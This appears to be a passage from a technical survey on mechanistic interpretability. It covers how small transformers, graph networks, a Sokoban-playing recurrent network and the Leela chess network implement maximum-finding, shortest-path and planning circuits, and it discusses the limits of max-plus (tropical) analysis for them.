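Ordinary attention can learn to find a maximum without a special layer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no ReLU units. Apart from the softmax, it only adds and multiplies matrices, so we can multiply the weight matrices together in advance and inspect the results.

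Two 64 × 64 tables contain nearly everything that matters. One gives the attention score from the last number in the list to each possible number. The scores hardly depend on the last number and rise by about 1.24 each time the number being scored increases by 1, so after softmax each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The other table shows how attending to each number affects each possible answer. Except for a few of the smallest numbers, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, so attending to 31 mainly supports the answer 31.

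On the list 31, 30, 12, 5, these scores give 31 about 77% of the attention and 30 about 23%. On 31, 30, 30, 30, the 31 still gets 53%. With one more 30 and the same scores, the four 30s would together get 54%, and the model would probably answer 30. The scores are sharp enough for lists of four, but the softmax limit described by Veličković and colleagues already appears with five numbers.

This analysis identifies both the candidates and their scores from the weights. It also predicts that a number's position in the list should not matter. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%. They needed only ordinary linear algebra. Max-plus algebra describes the ideal version, in which the head attends only to the largest number.

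Gross and colleagues then used their understanding to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy with much less computation than trying every list. These are three of their 102 proof strategies:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate tables | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the scores | 2 million | 70.2% |

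The 34-million-operation proof uses the fact that attention outputs a weighted average, so a model that is right on certain lists with at most three distinct numbers must also be right on lists that mix them. The proof that needs the least computation of the three saves further work by treating all numbers well below the maximum alike and assuming the worst case among them.

Errors compound in proofs that simplify the weights further. The score table is the product of several matrices, and a very simple pattern approximates it well. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but the bound must then allow for all the small errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes it useless. ARC had a similar problem when it rounded the weights of its recurrent ranking network.

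*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) treats uncertain quantities as independent instead of assuming the worst case. For a similar transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers, it used the weights to estimate the average probability the model gives the right answer as 0.99992, compared with a measured value of 0.99990. On 100 copies with noise added to the weights, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Such an estimate can be accurate where a short proof fails, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's performance.

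### Graph networks that learn Bellman–Ford

The clearest match between trained weights and the best-path recurrence comes from graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen et al., 2025) studies a version that applies a small ReLU network to each neighbour's numbers and the connecting edge's length, takes the minimum over neighbours, and applies a second small ReLU network to the result. This performs a Bellman–Ford step if the first network adds the neighbour's distance to the edge length and the second returns its input unchanged.

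A particular handful of small training graphs is provably enough to force this solution when the training objective adds a penalty for every nonzero weight. A network that comes close enough to the lowest possible value of the objective must carry out the intended number of Bellman–Ford steps on graphs of any size, with a small proportional error. This is because solving the training graphs takes at least as many nonzero weights as Bellman–Ford needs, and the penalty rules out any more.

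In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a related penalty found this solution for two steps. The first layer multiplied both distances and edge lengths by the same number a. The second layer multiplied the incoming distances by 1/a before adding the next edge length, which cancelled the scaling. The average relative error on test graphs with up to 200 nodes was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty.

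*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) repeated this training and searched the network's 18,240 connections for the circuit using attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much the output would change if a connection carried the signal from an altered input. This method recovered exactly the ten weights that the theory predicts. With only those ten weights, the test error was 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing them raised the error to about 21,871. Ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same circuit, so the sparse training had already largely isolated it, and no tropical method was necessary.

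A network that He and colleagues trained on two tasks shows why it matters to identify what a circuit compares. The network had to compute distances and also determine which nodes can be reached from the source, a task normally solved with breadth-first search. It answered every test case correctly, but its circuit for the second task applied a threshold to the internal distance instead of running a second search. The circuit multiplied that distance by −0.29 and added 2.65, which gives a positive result when the distance is below about 9.

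In all these networks, the designers supplied the minimum over neighbours, and the networks only had to learn the values to minimise. Mohsenvand also built in hard comparisons and a fixed rule for adding up route lengths. On a map of 250 towns, this version found the correct previous stop on the shortest route to every town. A more general version that carried real numbers from step to step found the correct stop for between 27 and 137 towns.

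Without such help, a network may solve the problem differently. *Spectral Journey* (2025) analyzed an ordinary transformer trained to predict shortest paths and found that it relied on distances between learned vectors representing the graph's edges, not on a step-by-step recurrence. The paper contrasts this with a six-layer transformer, studied by Brinkmann and co-workers in 2024, that learned an iterative procedure for finding paths in binary trees. So a transformer that solves shortest-path problems does not necessarily use dynamic programming.

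### Smooth functions in language models

An exact tropical formula is possible only for a function made of finitely many affine pieces, and many functions in current language models don't have this form. Softmax is curved at every finite β. Its input scores are products of queries and keys, which both depend on the input text, so the scores are generally quadratic in the input. Even if a hard maximum replaced softmax, the boundaries between winning tokens would be curved unless the keys were held fixed.

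Normalization layers cause another problem. A common type divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). No formula of finitely many maxima and sums computes this division for every vector. Su and Liu therefore restrict their exact region counts to a simplified transformer with hard attention, fixed keys, ReLU units and no normalization.

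Swish, a smooth version of ReLU, nearly equals ReLU for large positive or negative inputs but differs from it by up to 0.28 closer to zero. One could replace every smooth part of a model with a piecewise linear approximation and analyze the result exactly, but the findings would apply to the original model only if the approximation errors stayed small through all the layers.

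## Search-like circuits found in a Sokoban player and a chess network

A search-like circuit has to produce candidates as well as compare them. The most detailed evidence of such circuits in trained networks comes from a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a transformer that plays chess. Both networks contain curved functions, so neither has an exact tropical formula, and researchers studied them with other methods. Their findings still show what a detector of search would have to find.

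### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a Sokoban-playing network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Arthur Guez and co-workers introduced the DRC design in 2019. The network learns by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play without giving it a model of the game. It was trained for two billion steps on 900,000 levels, each a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes. It earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 points at every step.

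The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick. A layer updates each square mainly from the 3 × 3 block around it, using a kernel, a small set of weights that is the same everywhere on the board. After the last tick, an ordinary network with about 0.8 million weights turns the result into one of four moves.

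Within a layer, four gates control each number. Each gate takes a weighted sum of the encoded board, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output h, and passes it through a curved function:

i = tanh(…), j = σ(…), f = σ(…), o = tanh(…).

The function σ (the sigmoid) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The layer then updates a memory c and its output h:

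c ← f·c + i·j,

h ← o·tanh(c).

These equations would have no exact tropical formula even if straight pieces replaced the curves, because the layer also multiplies gates by one another, and the product of two linear functions is generally quadratic.

The first hint of planning came from the network's behaviour. Feeding it the opening position ten times before its first move gives it extra ticks to compute and raises its solve rate by 4.7%. The network also often makes a few idle moves before it starts pushing boxes, and its internal plan changes faster during those moves.

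In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside another DRC of the same size. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes given only the network's 32 activations at that square did far better than probes given the raw board. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and editing the network's representations of them changed what the agent did. The paths seemed to grow from both ends at once, which Bush and colleagues compared to a parallel bidirectional search.

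### Channels that store planned moves

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them each stand for one direction of movement, so they could read the plan without a probe. If the network plans to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares on the box's route and a "right" channel at the next two.

Twenty channels store box pushes, ten store the player's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

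To test this division, the researchers erased the values that chosen channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, cut it by 41.3%.

They also tried to make the agent take a different move by editing channels according to their labels, in 10,000 situations:

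| What the researchers edited | How often the agent made the new move |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Box and player channels together | 88.1% |
| Next-move channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Next-move channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Directions found by a box probe | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a player probe | 20.7% |

The two scores near 100% are weak evidence of planning, because those channels hold only the next move and sit just before the output. The box channels are more informative because they also hold pushes many steps ahead. The player channels score lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations. The probes do worse because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

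### Extending a plan from both ends

The plan starts from the picture of the board. The encoder that reads the picture has no nonlinear units, so the researchers could multiply its weights by a gate's weights to get a single 9 × 9 kernel for that gate. These kernels activate path channels on a few squares beside the boxes, the targets and the player.

Other kernels then lengthen the path. For pushes to the right, a forward kernel copies the activation one square to the right, which extends a path away from a box. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, which extends a path back from a target. Turn kernels copy activation from one direction's channel to another's. The forward and backward kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path tends to continue straight until negative values from a wall, target or box stop it.

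This clean picture comes from averaging many kernels. Most individual kernels are shifted by a square or have an extra active square or two.

An experiment on larger boards supports the account. On zigzag levels bigger than 15 × 15, the unmodified network failed because the activation faded as the path got longer. Multiplying the kernels that carry the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. But scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well than scaling all the hidden-state kernels, so the result does not show that the path kernels alone are responsible.

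### How one plan wins

Plans can fail or conflict, and the network handles the two cases differently.

When a path runs into a wall, the same kernels that extend paths carry the wall's negative value back along the path. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued straight, turned and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to the junction and weakened that branch until another branch replaced it. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

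They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which store moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, but in only 48.9% for short-term channels, which cover about the next 10 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues note that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, and that they did not filter out those cases. Even so, the test gives much clearer evidence of backtracking for distant moves than for those about to happen.

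When two routes are possible, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square. The kernels between them subtract each direction's activation from the others, and the sigmoid gates push the weaker ones towards zero. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the result as an approximate argmax. On a level they built with two equally good routes, both plans were active at first, but small differences in the kernels made one slightly stronger, and it shut down the other within two steps. When they cut the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both plans stayed active.

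The long-term channels don't take part in this competition. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the second push while a short-term channel handles the first. Once the first push is over, it no longer inhibits the second, which moves into a short-term channel.

Although the network was trained with a penalty for every step, the winning activation doesn't measure how short a route is. Short routes normally win because they connect first. In another test, the researchers planted two partial plans for the same box, one for a 13-square route and one for a 7-square route. When each plan had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter.

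### What remains unexplained in Sokoban

The mechanism appears stable across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and mutual inhibition in most of them. In the main network, the pattern of inhibition was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

Their account does not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save walking. It also does not explain why moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter little, but nobody knows what they do.

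Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. It clearly generates plans and selects among them, so it contains a search-like circuit. It is less clear whether it meets the stricter 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The researchers argue that the path activations serve as a learned value function, but they also say the activations do not capture a plan's length.

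### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. The interpretability studies examine only the network that proposes moves, with the search program turned off. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It learned from the search program's output, since it was trained to match the distribution of moves that the program explored.

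In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues gave the first evidence that the network considers future moves. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not. In these studies, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the next turn of the player who made the first move, after the opponent's reply.

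Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If the correct move became much less likely, that square held information the network needed. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

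One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry this information to the present decision. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single attention weight that links the third move's destination to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

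### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and found weaker evidence for more distant moves. Patching the fifth move's square has a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, but patching the seventh's has only a small one. A probe for the seventh move does only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Seven moves is therefore about the limit of what these methods can detect.

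The effects also depend strongly on the type of puzzle. Patching the whole output of the layer-12 head has its largest average effect when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves to another square. The effect is 0.73 in log odds, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The head responds to similar patterns later in a line, so the network seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves. Other heads are more active in positions that don't lead to checkmate.

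To study alternatives, Cruz needed positions in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves and each move led to a predictable continuation, giving two lines, A and B. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the destination of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. The layer-12 head appeared to process the two lines separately, with little information passing between them.

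This is good evidence that the network represents the consequences of both lines, but it does not show that the network compares them before the output. A softmax turns the final move scores into probabilities, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even if A's score stays the same. The same result would appear if the network scored each line separately and only the softmax compared them. Cruz also could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

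### Correct solutions that later layers override

A follow-up shows that finding look-ahead in a network is not enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that the chess network would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

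Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, as before, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward layer often replaced it with a wrong one.

The rejected moves were mostly aggressive. A sacrifice was part of the solution in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and this recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more but failed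 129 that it had solved before. These results support their explanation, but they do not know how the weights implement the preference.

A selection detector might correctly identify the candidates, their scores and the winner at layer 12 and still predict the wrong move, because a later layer adds a different consideration.

### The methods that found these circuits

None of these studies used a tropical method. The Sokoban results came from probes, inspection of individual channels and kernels, and interventions on activations and weights. The chess results came from activation patching, attention ablation, probes, steering and reading out intermediate layers. The chapter headings of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a broad survey of the field, cover all these techniques except the simple inspection of channels, but they include no tropical methods.

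Like the Sokoban network, the chess network is unsuitable for an exact tropical formula. Its feed-forward layers use squared ReLU, which outputs z² for positive z, and other parts use a smooth function called Mish. Attention uses softmax, and every layer normalizes its output. The network scores an ordinary move by multiplying a vector for the starting square by a vector for the destination.

### What a max-plus analysis would have to recover

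Replacing the Sokoban network's curved functions and products with a close piecewise linear approximation would give a network with a tropical formula, but the search would not be easy to see in that formula.

The candidates are paths, but no single unit or linear term in the Sokoban network represents a path, whereas each linear term in the best-path recurrence is a complete plan. A route that goes down and then right is spread across several squares in at least two channels, and each direction of box push has between three and six channels. Some channels use negative values for planned moves. Many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct for this before they could interpret them. An analysis would have to undo the shifts and signs, then group the activity into connected routes.

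The scores are the activations of the competing directions at the box's square. They depend on how strongly and how soon a path from the target reaches that square, so the analysis has to follow activation across the board over several ticks. The network doesn't compute a sum of step costs, so looking for one would fail.

The comparison is spread over time as well. In the level with two equally good routes, both were visible at the second tick of the first step, and the choice at the box's square was settled four ticks later, after 12 more layer updates. A simplified model shows why this matters. Let u and v be the strengths of the "down" and "right" plans at the box's square, and suppose that each tick applies

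u ← ReLU(1.5u − v),

v ← ReLU(1.5v − u).

Starting from 1 and 0.9, the values develop as follows:

| Tick | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0 |

At the first tick, the second unit compares 1.5v with u, so the "right" plan survives if v is more than two-thirds of u. It survives two ticks only if v is more than about 92% of u, and three ticks only if v is more than about 98% of u. No single unit compares u with v directly, so an analysis of one tick would find two comparators with the wrong thresholds. A max-plus expansion of several ticks would reveal the comparison, because the threshold for survival approaches v = u with each tick.

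In the real network, such an expansion would be enormous. Each move takes three ticks, and each tick updates four gates in 32 channels on 100 squares in each of three layers, for a total of 115,200 gate values per move. Even if each gate had only one on–off switch, there would be far too many regions to list, since MNIST classifiers with 16 hidden units already had more than 10,000 regions.

Recording the gates' values on one board and treating them as fixed, as one does with an activation pattern, would take less computation but hide much of the selection. The "right" channel can suppress the "down" channel by closing its j gate. With the gates fixed, the formula would contain the result of this competition but not the mechanism that produced it.

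Near the output, the network has a pooling step that explicitly takes the maximum of each next-move channel over the whole board. Each channel is strongly active only at the player's square, so the maximum mostly copies the value there to every other square and does not choose between plans. A method that looked for maxima would easily find this step but miss the gradual competition between routes.

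A Sokoban player built from ReLU units without gates would be a fairer test for tropical methods. But Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed only DRC networks and caution that other architectures may learn a different algorithm.
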